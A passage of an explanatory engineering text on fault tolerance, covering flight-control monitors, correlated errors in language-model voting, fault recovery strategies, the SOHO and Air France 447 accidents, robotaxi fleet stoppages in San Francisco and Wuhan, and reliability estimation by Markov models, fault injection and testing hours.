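Airliners have the same weakness in their control laws. The two halves of a flight-control computer may run different software, but both usually implement the same set of requirements. EASA commissioned research into monitors with separate requirements, which check whether the aircraft's behaviour is reasonable without recalculating the correct command. In *Validation Activities for Flight Control Law Monitors*, Hübener, Arnold and colleagues describe a simple monitor that raises an alarm if the aircraft banks more than 70 degrees, and another that does so if it rolls faster than 6 degrees per second while the pilot is not commanding a roll. A comparator checks the normal control law's command against the command from a much simpler backup law.

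Hübener, Luckner and Weber, in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor*, combined 24 such functions and tested them on a simulated regional jet. They had no collection of real requirement errors, so they imitated the effects of such errors by replacing commands or altering the control software. In 857 tests with 26 types of failure, the combined monitor caught at least 96 per cent of each type in which a command ran away to an extreme value. It did worse when one of the aircraft's protection functions switched on for no reason, detecting 75 per cent of these failures for angle-of-attack protection, 67 per cent for overspeed protection and 38 per cent for pitch-angle protection.

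An unnecessary activation of the angle-of-attack protection pushed down the nose of Qantas Flight 72, although wrong sensor data caused that activation and the researchers assumed correct data. Such failures are hard to detect because the aircraft may stay within its normal limits while not responding to the pilot. The check for sluggish response to pitch commands runs only when the stick moves more than half its range, and the simulated pilot never moved it that far. A real pilot who got no response would probably pull harder.

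The researchers also ran 1,348 tests without any failure. One function, which checks that the nose moves in the direction the pilot commands, raised false alarms in 15.5 per cent of the tests under normal conditions. Several others were quiet in normal flight but raised false alarms in up to 22 per cent of tests with a gust so severe that an aircraft meets it about once in 70,000 flight hours. Higher thresholds would prevent these false alarms but miss some real failures, as with a single sensor.

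The project's final report, *Flight control laws and air data monitors* (Ziehm, 2024), recommends 12 of the functions, some of which still need work to prevent false alarms. The project assumed that the aircraft could switch to a backup control law without errors, and it did not compare the safety benefit of monitors with that of other methods. Its results support the idea that separate requirements can expose mistakes that two implementations of the same requirements would share, but they do not yet show that the monitor would make an airliner safer.

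### Votes among learned models

N-version programming was long used mainly in safety-critical systems because it is expensive. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. A machine could also apply the idea to the models themselves by giving several learned components the same question and taking a vote. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, the benefit depends on whether separately trained models are likely to fail on the same inputs.

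Experiments suggest that different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models and measures how often two of them give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, models picking among the wrong answers at random would agree 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, shared more errors.

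More accurate models also had more errors in common, even though the measure counts only questions that both models got wrong. An engineer who picks the three most accurate models for a vote is therefore also picking models that tend to be wrong together. Part of the effect may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are nearly right and good models are especially likely to choose them. Whatever the cause, two models that give the same wrong answer will outvote a third that is right.

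*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures the same problem in forecasts. Three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, estimated probabilities for 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the mean almost unchanged, at 0.78.

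If three forecasts have equally large errors of variance σ², and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of

σ²(1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3.

If the models' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.77, averaging the models makes the typical error only 8 per cent smaller than that of one model. If the errors were independent, it would be 42 per cent smaller. Even averaging an unlimited number of models with the same correlation could reduce the error by no more than 12 per cent.

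For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from earlier research that used different questions. Correlation depends on the questions as well as on how similar the forecasters are, because an event that surprises everyone makes all their forecasts wrong in the same direction. The comparison with humans is therefore less certain than the finding that these three models add little to one another.

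Neither experiment gives a beta factor for the networks that recognise objects in a car or aircraft. Both used text, and a designer would have to measure shared errors on the machine's own sensor data. The model of Eckhardt and Lee does show what to look for. Training data does part of the job of a specification, and separately trained networks can have the same gaps in it. Suppose that almost no training images contain an overturned lorry, and that a network trained on them misses such a lorry with a probability of 0.9. If three networks vote, and each misses it independently with that probability, the majority misses it with a probability of

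3 × 0.9² − 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.97.

Voting makes the result worse on inputs that most of the networks get wrong. One such input can also affect many vehicles at once in a fleet of driverless cars with identical software (see "What a machine does after it detects a fault"). A fourth network trained on the same images would probably miss the lorry too. Radar has a better chance of detecting it, because an object that is hard to recognise in a picture may still return a strong echo.

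## What a machine does after it detects a fault

Voting hides a fault only while most of the copies are right. Otherwise, the machine must repeat the calculation, restart from a saved state, switch to a spare, continue with reduced function, or stop. Designers usually let it first try the response that gives up the least function, because most hardware faults do not last. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) assumes that a chip suffers a transient failure at most once in 1,000 hours and a permanent one at most once in 10 million hours.

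### Trying again

A retry runs the same calculation a second time. It requires a stored copy of the inputs and enough time before the deadline. If a calculation takes 4 milliseconds and the command is due 10 milliseconds after it starts, there is time for only one retry. A retry works only if the fault has gone away. On Ariane 5, a retry would have failed because the value would still have been too large for a 16-bit integer.

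Repeating a long calculation from the beginning wastes time. Reghenzani, Guo and Fornaciari, in *Software Fault Tolerance in Real-Time Systems*, describe an alternative in which the program saves its state at intervals, called checkpoints, and restarts from the latest one after a fault. Suppose that a calculation takes C milliseconds, that the program divides it into n equal parts, and that saving the state after each part takes s milliseconds. If a fault spoils one part and the program notices before saving, it repeats only that part, and the total time is

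C + ns + C/n.

With C = 8, s = 0.5 and four parts, a run with one fault takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 16 for a complete repeat. But every run without a fault takes 10 milliseconds instead of 8. With 20 parts, a run with one fault would take 18.4 milliseconds, which is longer than a complete repeat.

Restarting from a saved state fails if that state is wrong. Kopetz notes that a transient fault can leave a lasting error in a computer's stored data, so redundant computers have to vote on that data regularly. The saved state can also be out of date. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second restores its position from one second ago, that position will be 30 metres behind the car. Some faults disappear when the machine is switched off and on again, but Reghenzani and colleagues explain that engineers of systems with strict deadlines usually treat these faults as permanent because a reboot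 takes too long.

The machine also needs a rule for when to stop retrying. According to Kopetz, one transient failure does not reveal its cause, but a series of them can. More than half of transient failures may come from physical defects that appear intermittently, and more often as the chip gets closer to permanent failure. If a healthy chip fails at random once in 1,000 hours, the probability of three failures in a particular hour is about

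0.001³ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A computer that has to restart three times in an hour probably has a defect, unless something outside it, such as lightning, is disturbing it.

### Switching to a spare

A hot standby performs the same calculations as the active computer, but the machine does not use its results until the active one fails. A cold standby only keeps its stored data up to date. This saves processing time but makes the takeover slower.

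When a flight-control computer fails on an airliner, another must take over quickly. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) explains that each computer continuously sends a signal that it is healthy, which stops as soon as the computer loses its outputs. A standby then takes over almost instantly, with little or no jerk in the control surfaces. The aircraft performs normally with one of its five main computers out of action, and it can fly safely with only one working.

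A spare can break without anyone noticing, because nothing depends on it yet. Airbus's computers typically test themselves at power-up, so at least once a day. If a spare breaks once in 10,000 hours on average, a daily test leaves a chance of about 0.1 per cent that it is already broken when the aircraft needs it. With a test every 1,000 hours, the chance is about 5 per cent. A healthy spare can still fail for the same reason as the computer it replaces, as on Ariane 5 and at Taipei. If its stored data differs from the failed computer's, the control surfaces may jump when it takes over.

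### Continuing with less

Some damaged parts remain useful. A processor with a broken cooling system can keep working at a lower speed, and a computer with one stuck bit in its memory can avoid that location. Airbus applies the same idea to a whole aircraft by giving the flight controls several modes, called laws, that depend on progressively less equipment.

| Mode | Effect of moving the sidestick forward or back | Stall protection |
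|---|---|---|
| Normal law | Requests a manoeuvre, and the computers calculate the elevator position | Yes |
| Alternate law | Much the same as in normal law | No |
| Direct law | Moves the elevators in proportion to the stick | No |
| Mechanical backup | None; the pilots use the rudder and the trim of the horizontal tail | No |

Normal law needs reliable sensors because the computers continually compare the manoeuvre the pilot requested with what the aircraft is doing. They accept sensor data only if at least two independent sources agree. According to Briere and colleagues, after two or three failures the computers can no longer make this comparison and change to direct law, which does not use measurements of the aircraft's motion. Alternate law, the reduced mode that Qantas Flight 72 entered during its second pitch-down, is a step between the two.

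The mechanical backup also affected the aircraft's design. Moving the centre of gravity backwards reduces drag but makes an aircraft less stable. Airbus estimated that moving it past a certain point would bring no significant gain, and kept the aircraft stable enough to fly without computers.

A reduced mode becomes dangerous if the pilots don't realise what they have lost. Airbus's basic rule is to attract the crew's attention only when a failure requires them to act, now or later. Losing the protections that keep the aircraft within its limits triggers an amber caution and a simple sound, which signal that no immediate action is necessary. That is reasonable if the pilots have good instruments, but faulty sensor data can remove the protections and mislead the pilots at the same time.

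### What counts as a safe state

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by learned models, concludes that no response to a fault is safe for every machine. Stopping can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching something. A train can usually brake and wait, but a train on fire in a tunnel is often safer if it keeps going until it is outside. An aircraft has to stay in the air until it reaches a runway, so its designers cannot rely on stopping as the final fallback.

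Most spacecraft can wait for instructions from Earth after detecting a fault. In safe mode, a spacecraft typically switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and listens for those instructions. It still needs power, a working radio, and some way to find the Sun and measure its own rotation. But a probe firing its engine to enter orbit around a planet cannot stop and wait, because it would fly past.

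SOHO, a solar observatory operated by ESA and NASA, was nearly lost in June 1998 because its safe mode depended on a gyroscope that was switched off. The safe mode used gyroscope A to control the spacecraft's roll, while gyroscope B separately checked for excessive roll. A joint ESA and NASA investigation board found that operators had changed a command sequence to switch A off and reduce wear, but had left out the command that would let it restart in an emergency. The operators had also left B on a setting that made its readings about 20 times too high, which triggered the safe mode on the evening of 24 June.

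The operators corrected B's setting but did not notice that A had stopped. The control electronics treated a small constant error in A's signal as a roll and fired thrusters to counter it, which made the spacecraft spin faster and faster. B correctly detected the spin and triggered the safe mode again. Because the two gyroscopes gave different readings, the operators concluded that B was faulty and switched it off. SOHO then turned away from the Sun, lost power and stopped transmitting, a little over five hours after the first alarm.

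Ground stations received no signal from the spacecraft for more than five weeks, and engineers had to thaw its frozen fuel before they could restore normal operation in September. No part had broken before the emergency. The board found that the team had tried to recover too hastily, and that it could have prevented the loss at any time in the five-hour emergency by checking whether gyroscope A was spinning.

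### The never-give-up strategy

No machine can tolerate every combination of faults without interruption. Kopetz therefore asks designers to write down two sets of assumptions. The first covers faults that the system must tolerate with no effect on its essential services, such as the arbitrary failure of any single chip. The Time-Triggered Architecture recovers from such a failure within two rounds of its transmission timetable. The second covers rare events, such as a massive electrical disturbance that temporarily interrupts all communication and disables several computers. For these, the designer prepares what Kopetz calls a "never-give-up" strategy, which allows some loss of service and is meant to preserve the rest.

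A rule that works for a single fault can make a larger one worse. It makes sense to disconnect a computer whose two halves disagree while another can take over, but the A330 at Taipei lost all three of its primary computers this way. A last-resort strategy might keep the final computer connected despite the disagreement, or restart all three together. In a car with electronic brakes, it might hold the current braking force while every computer restarts.

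A last-resort strategy needs a reliable sign that the normal assumptions no longer hold. It will interrupt working computers if it starts after an ordinary fault, and starting too late may make recovery impossible. Kopetz calls the statement of these assumptions the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system, partly because engineers cannot design the last resort without knowing which faults ordinary fault tolerance can handle.

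### Air France Flight 447

On an airliner, the last resort is often to hand control to the crew. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. In its 2012 final report, the French investigation agency, the BEA, attributed the start of the accident to ice crystals that blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and at 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls changed from normal to alternate law, so the aircraft no longer had stall protection.

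The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The blockage cleared and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

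A check intended to reject bad data made the situation more confusing. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, on the assumption that an aircraft in flight is never that slow. In the deep stall, the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back.

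The automation had detected the inconsistent speeds and stopped using them, as its designers intended. The rest depended on two surprised pilots recognising the problem, and the BEA found that they had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. It also studied 13 other cases of lost speed readings on A330s and A340s. Those crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents, although some did not recognise the problem either. A handover in cruise can therefore work, but it places the greatest demands on the crew when their instruments are least reliable. In the accident, the aircraft left its safe range of speeds and angles in less than a minute, so a pilot who needed longer to understand the situation faced a harder recovery.

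### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car has nobody to take over when a part fails, so it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering association, defines this in its standard J3016 (2021) as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. Depending on what still works, the car may stop in its lane, move out of traffic or return to its depot. A car that has lost one camera may still reach a parking space, but one whose main computer has failed may only be able to brake in a straight line. "Minimal" therefore means the lowest risk available at that moment, which can still be considerable if the car stops on a motorway at night.

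Many operators have the car contact a remote employee for advice before it stops. This works well for isolated problems, because one employee can help many cars in turn.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose sharply, a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

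A simple calculation shows how quickly such a queue can stop a fleet. Suppose that 1,000 cars share ten remote employees, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 1,200 an hour. If each car normally sends one request every two hours, 500 arrive in an hour and there is hardly any wait. During a power cut, each car might instead send one for every 15 minutes it spends driving, or four an hour. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the numbers settle where the requests match what the staff can answer:

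1,200 ÷ 4 = 300 cars driving.

The other 700 are standing still, each for an average of

700 ÷ 1,200 hours = 35 minutes.

An eightfold rise in requests has stopped 70 per cent of the fleet, although no car is broken. Avoiding the backlog would take at least 34 employees, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

The number of cars that stopped is uncertain. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles manually at least 63 times. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The count of stoppages is more plausible than a count of separate cars, because one car can stop several times and Waymo's whole fleet had only a little over 2,500 vehicles across five metropolitan areas.

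Emergency services also had to wait. The Voice of San Francisco quotes the city's emergency director as saying that her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats every car as independent.

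Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It has since begun sending the fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars need fewer confirmations from staff to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This reduces the load on staff during a power cut, but does little in an emergency that makes every car need help for some other reason.

### Wuhan, March 2026

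On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at about 8:57 p.m. (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside. Police reported no injuries.

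In their preliminary findings, the police blamed an unspecified "system failure". 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site Ifeng, claims without naming a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and that this triggered a minimal-risk strategy of stopping where they were. The column also mentions several rear-end collisions, but the news agency EFE reported that there were no accidents. In late July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) stated that neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause.

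The lost-connection explanation is plausible because it would explain why so many cars stopped at once, but another shared cause, such as a faulty software update or a wrong command from a central server, could have had the same effect. For a single car with a fault, stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on may be the best choice, since traffic can go around it and a recovery crew can reach it. When 100 cars do this on the same roads, they block traffic, recovery crews and one another. The safety case for one car's fallback often depends on free road space and available staff, and many cars stopping at once can use up both.

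### New rules in 2026

Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April. The freeze prevented companies from adding vehicles, starting trials or entering new cities, according to Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). Regulators completed a safety review of the industry in late June and gradually resumed licensing. By 3 August, passengers could reportedly hail Apollo Go cars again in parts of Wuhan (凤凰网科技, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). The Ifeng column describes a draft national standard that addresses the suspected weakness by requiring the car to handle the situation safely with its own equipment if communication is unstable or remote help fails.

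California concentrated on emergency services. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April, and Digital Policy Alert gives 1 July as the start date for the emergency provisions. Operators must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). When officials close an area in an emergency, operators have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that a later rule penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Texas introduced licensing and required emergency response plans, as EMS1's *Texas tightens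 robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June.

In November the DMV also banned Waymo from the state's freeways, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* links the ban to cars that drove through construction zones.

The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold, but it does not shorten the queue of cars waiting for a remote operator. A car stuck in that queue may be unable to leave a closed area within two minutes. A bill in the state senate, SB 1246, would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. That would add capacity, although enough operators for ordinary days could still be too few for a city-wide emergency.

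Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail that regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than either stoppage because it could disable the traffic lights and the cars' connection to their remote staff at the same time. Koopman and Missy Cummings of George Mason University also want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

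## Calculating how reliable a fault-tolerant machine is

Engineers estimate how often parts will break and how often the machine's response will go wrong. For example, a spare can already be broken when the machine needs it, and the SOHO spacecraft's safe mode depended on a gyroscope that its operators had switched off. Engineers then compare the machine's estimated failure rate with a target, such as the FAA's 1 in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure.

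### Fault trees and failure-modes analysis

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to its causes. For the airliner with three yaw-rate sensors, the outcome might be that a wrong yaw rate reaches the rudder. An OR gate joins alternative causes, such as wrong readings from two sensors or a fault in a connector that carries all three signals. An AND gate joins events that must happen together, such as the failures of sensors 1 and 2. If the events are rare and independent, engineers add probabilities at an OR gate and multiply them at an AND gate. With a probability of 10⁻⁴ per flight for each sensor and 10⁻⁷ for the connector, the total is

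3 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

The connector accounts for most of this. The tree also shows that the connector failing alone can cause the outcome, and the FAA does not accept a catastrophic failure that has a single cause.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. Engineers list each component, the ways it might fail (a yaw-rate sensor might go silent, stick or drift), the effect of each failure on the rest of the machine, and how the machine would detect it. FMEA is good at finding single failures with serious effects, but it includes only those that somebody thought of. Before Qantas Flight 72, the supplier's list of possible faults did not include a unit producing many spikes.

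### Counting the working channels

Basic fault trees ignore the order of events, which can matter. For example, a wrong command may get through if a monitor breaks before the computer it watches, but the monitor's failure does no harm if it has already disconnected the computer.

A Markov model accounts for the order of events by representing the machine as a set of states, with a rate for each transition between them. It assumes that the next change depends only on the present state, not on how the machine got there. In the simplest version, each state is the number of working channels. *The Art of Fault-Tolerant System Reliability Modeling* (Butler and Johnson, 1990) covers machines that start with three or four channels and drop the ones that fail.

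Suppose that each channel breaks at a rate λ. A triplex machine, which has three channels, leaves its starting state at a rate of 3λ because any of the three may break. It then runs on two. When one of those breaks, no majority remains, so the model counts this as a system failure. If P₃ and P₂ are the probabilities of having three and two working channels, then

dP₃/dt = −3λP₃ and dP₂/dt = 3λP₃ − 2λP₂.

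For a short mission of t hours, a three-channel machine whose channels each fail at a rate of λ per hour has a probability of system failure of about 3λ²t². A quadruplex machine, with four channels, can lose two channels and keep working, so its probability of failure is about 4λ³t³. With λ at 1 in 10,000 per hour and a one-hour mission, the probabilities are 3 in 100 million and 4 in a trillion. On these figures, the fourth channel makes system failure about 7,500 times less likely.

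### Why coverage dominates

These equations assume that the machine handles every fault correctly. In practice, it may disconnect the wrong channel, or a fault may spread before the machine isolates it. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider of IBM introduced coverage, the probability that a system recovers when a fault occurs, into reliability models in *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems* (1969).

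If the coverage is c, the machine handles only that share of first faults correctly and moves to the state with one channel fewer. The remaining share, 1 − c, leads straight to system failure. The probabilities of failure become approximately

3λ(1 − c)t + 3λ²t² for three channels, and

4λ(1 − c)t + 4λ³t³ for four.

| Faults mishandled | Three channels | Four channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
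| 1 in 100,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

If the machine mishandles 1 fault in 1,000, the fourth channel makes it slightly less reliable. Four channels have a third more faults than three, and each fault has the same chance of bringing down the whole machine. The two designs are equally reliable when 1 − c is about 3λ, so the fourth channel helps only if the machine mishandles fewer than 3 faults in 10,000.

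Lala and Harper calculated that a machine with such channels must mishandle fewer than 1 fault in 100,000 to meet a target of 1 in a billion (see "Voting among redundant copies"). They used the failure rate of one channel. Four channels produce four times as many faults, so in the model the limit is fewer than 1 in 400,000.

Lala and Harper argue that FMEA cannot demonstrate such a figure. Even a very long list of faults does not show how common the missing ones are. A design that tolerates Byzantine faults avoids this problem because it does not depend on a list.

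### Measuring coverage with deliberate faults

In fault injection, engineers put faults into a machine or a simulation of it and count how many it handles correctly. If the machine mishandles a share u of faults, the probability that it handles n randomly chosen faults correctly is (1 − u)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/u. Engineers therefore need about 300,000 injections, all handled correctly, to show with 95 per cent confidence that u is below 1 in 100,000.

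Johnson and Butler consider a five-channel machine that may fail in at most 1 in a billion 10-hour missions. If each channel fails once in 100,000 hours on average, the machine may mishandle only about 2 faults in a million. Testing this would take over a million fault injections. At one minute each, they would take almost 1.9 years of continuous testing. Johnson and Butler consider one minute optimistic because some faults stay latent for longer.

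In *A Generic Dual Core Architecture with Error Containment* (2004), Kottke and Steininger tested a self-checking pair of processor cores designed for cars. The cores share a chip, a clock and a power supply, so one electrical disturbance could affect both. The second core runs 1.5 clock cycles behind the first to keep such a disturbance from causing the same error in each.

Kottke and Steininger injected faults into a gate-level model of the chip. They held the signal at each logic gate input at 0 in one test and at 1 in another while the chip ran a test program. A fault-free copy ran in step for comparison. Of 114,662 faults, 106,399 produced a detectable error or a difference from the copy, and the chip detected every fault that affected its outputs. But it detected 15,619 faults only after the faulty core had written to memory or another device. Kottke and Steininger then added a circuit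 that holds back each write until the comparison is complete. In a second run, 107,792 of 117,410 faults became active, and the chip detected every harmful write before or during the write.

The researchers tried both stuck values at every gate input, so repeating the experiment with the same program would add nothing. If those 107,792 faults had instead been a random sample of real ones, they would show only that the chip misses fewer than about 1 in 36,000. The remaining uncertainty is whether real faults behave like signals stuck at 0 or 1. The Space Shuttle's cracked diode, for example, produced undersized pulses, which a model that allows only 0 and 1 cannot represent.

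Random injection also wastes many tests. *Layered Fault Tolerance for Distributed Embedded Systems* (Barbosa, 2008) reports that 80 to 90 per cent of randomly injected faults often have no effect, for instance because the program overwrites a flipped bit before reading it. Coverage therefore depends on whether these harmless faults are included. Suppose 850 of 1,000 injected faults do nothing and the machine mishandles 15 of the other 150. Coverage is 98.5 per cent of all faults but only 90 per cent of those that cause an error. The Markov model can use either figure if its failure rate includes the same kind of fault. Combining the higher coverage with a rate that includes only faults that cause errors would make the machine look almost seven times safer than it is.

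Barbosa's remedy is to flip a bit only immediately before the program reads it. This reduces the number of tests needed but can bias the result. A value that waits in memory for a second is exposed to radiation 1,000 times longer than one that waits for a millisecond, yet both may count as one test. He also warns that the injection tool may have defects. His injections still exposed two design flaws in an extension he had written for a small operating system. Injected faults can reveal such flaws even if they don't occur in realistic proportions, so fault injection is more convincing as a way to find weaknesses than as a way to measure very high coverage.

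### How many failure-free hours support a claim

Testing the complete machine in realistic conditions avoids having to guess which faults matter. If the machine fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt).

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5 per cent when λt is about 3. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers therefore need about 3/λ hours without a failure.

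| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours | Time with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

A single failure during the test raises the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a stricter target of 1 failure in a billion 10-hour missions. At that rate, 10,000 copies tested at once would run for an average of 114 years before one failed, and they write that cost rarely allows testing more than ten.

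Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a test. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

If a machine has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no other evidence can give it an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. An observer with prior evidence can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the prior evidence. An observer who concludes after a 1,000-hour test that the machine has an even chance of lasting a million hours must essentially have believed this before the test.

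A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will meet its target. If a development method has met its target in all n previous projects, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, this is 92 per cent, so the next product still has an 8 per cent chance of missing its target.

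Correcting faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take much longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so the test hours before it are weaker evidence that the new version is reliable.

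Littlewood and Strigini write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheaper computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. A thousand simulators running 340 times faster than real time could complete 3 billion simulated hours in about a year. The result would depend on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right. Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to every system, because the evidence engineers can collect varies.

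Littlewood and Strigini also describe a disagreement about whether to use probabilities for design faults. Some experts they respect think such numbers make it tempting to deceive oneself, and want better development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini answer that deciding which practices are better also requires estimating how often the resulting systems will fail. Their argument is a good reason to state the uncertainty in numbers, but the evidence needed to estimate those numbers is still missing.

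### When the inputs determine the failure rate

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli explain that a program gives a right or wrong answer to each input, and that its failures look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. If Q(x) is how often input x occurs in service, and f(x) is 1 when the program fails on x and 0 otherwise, the probability of failure per input is

p = Σ Q(x) f(x).

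The sum covers all possible inputs, so p can change even if the program does not. Littlewood and Strigini therefore warn that a measured reliability applies only to a particular environment.

The same formula applies to a learned component with fixed weights. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 1 of a million daytime images and in 1 of 10,000 images from rainy nights. If rainy nights make up 1 per cent of the test images, the overall rate is about 2 in a million. In a city where they make up 20 per cent, it is about 21 in a million, although nothing in the car has broken. A Markov model that gives the network a constant failure rate would not account for this change or for several copies failing on the same scene.

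Fault injection does not measure this risk either. Flipping bits in a network's stored weights tests how the network responds to hardware faults (see "Detecting when a learned component is wrong"), but it does not test whether an undamaged network recognises a pedestrian in the rain.

Butler and Finelli's target also shows how far ordinary accuracy tests fall short. At ten inputs a second, 1 failure in a billion 10-hour missions allows

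10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁵

failures per input. The comparison with image tests is rough, because many recognition mistakes are harmless and successive images are alike. But a test set of a million images could not come close to supporting such a figure. Testers also need to know the right answer for every image. If people label 1 image in 1,000 wrongly, the testers cannot measure a much lower error rate without checking the labels again.

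If a network causes no dangerous failure in 30,000 hours of driving, its rate of such failures is probably below 1 in 10,000 per hour. A hundred cars could complete this test in 300 hours each, but the roads and weather would have to match those in service. The developers would have to repeat the test after retraining the network, because retraining can change its answer to any input. To reach 1 in a billion per hour, the other parts of the machine would have to prevent all but 1 in 100,000 of the network's dangerous failures from causing harm. If they cannot, the alternative Littlewood and Strigini describe is to openly set a less strict requirement, as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

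## Proving that a design tolerates faults

Nobody can test a flight computer for a billion hours, and passing one test is weak evidence about a slightly different case, because a single changed bit can make a program take a different path. A mathematical proof can cover every case, but only for a model of the machine. In a talk for SRI (1994), Rushby explained that a proof shows that the machine works as long as the faults are not too many or too severe, while a reliability model gives the probability that this condition holds.

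### Faults as extra transitions

To prove that a machine has some property, engineers describe it as a set of variables and a set of actions. A state is one value for each variable, and an action changes the state when a given condition is true. For an airliner with three yaw-rate sensors, the variables include the three readings, and one action sets the rudder command from the median reading.

A fault is simply another action. The designer adds a variable called *bad*, which starts as "none", and two actions that the program cannot prevent:

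- If *bad* is "none", set it to 1, 2 or 3.
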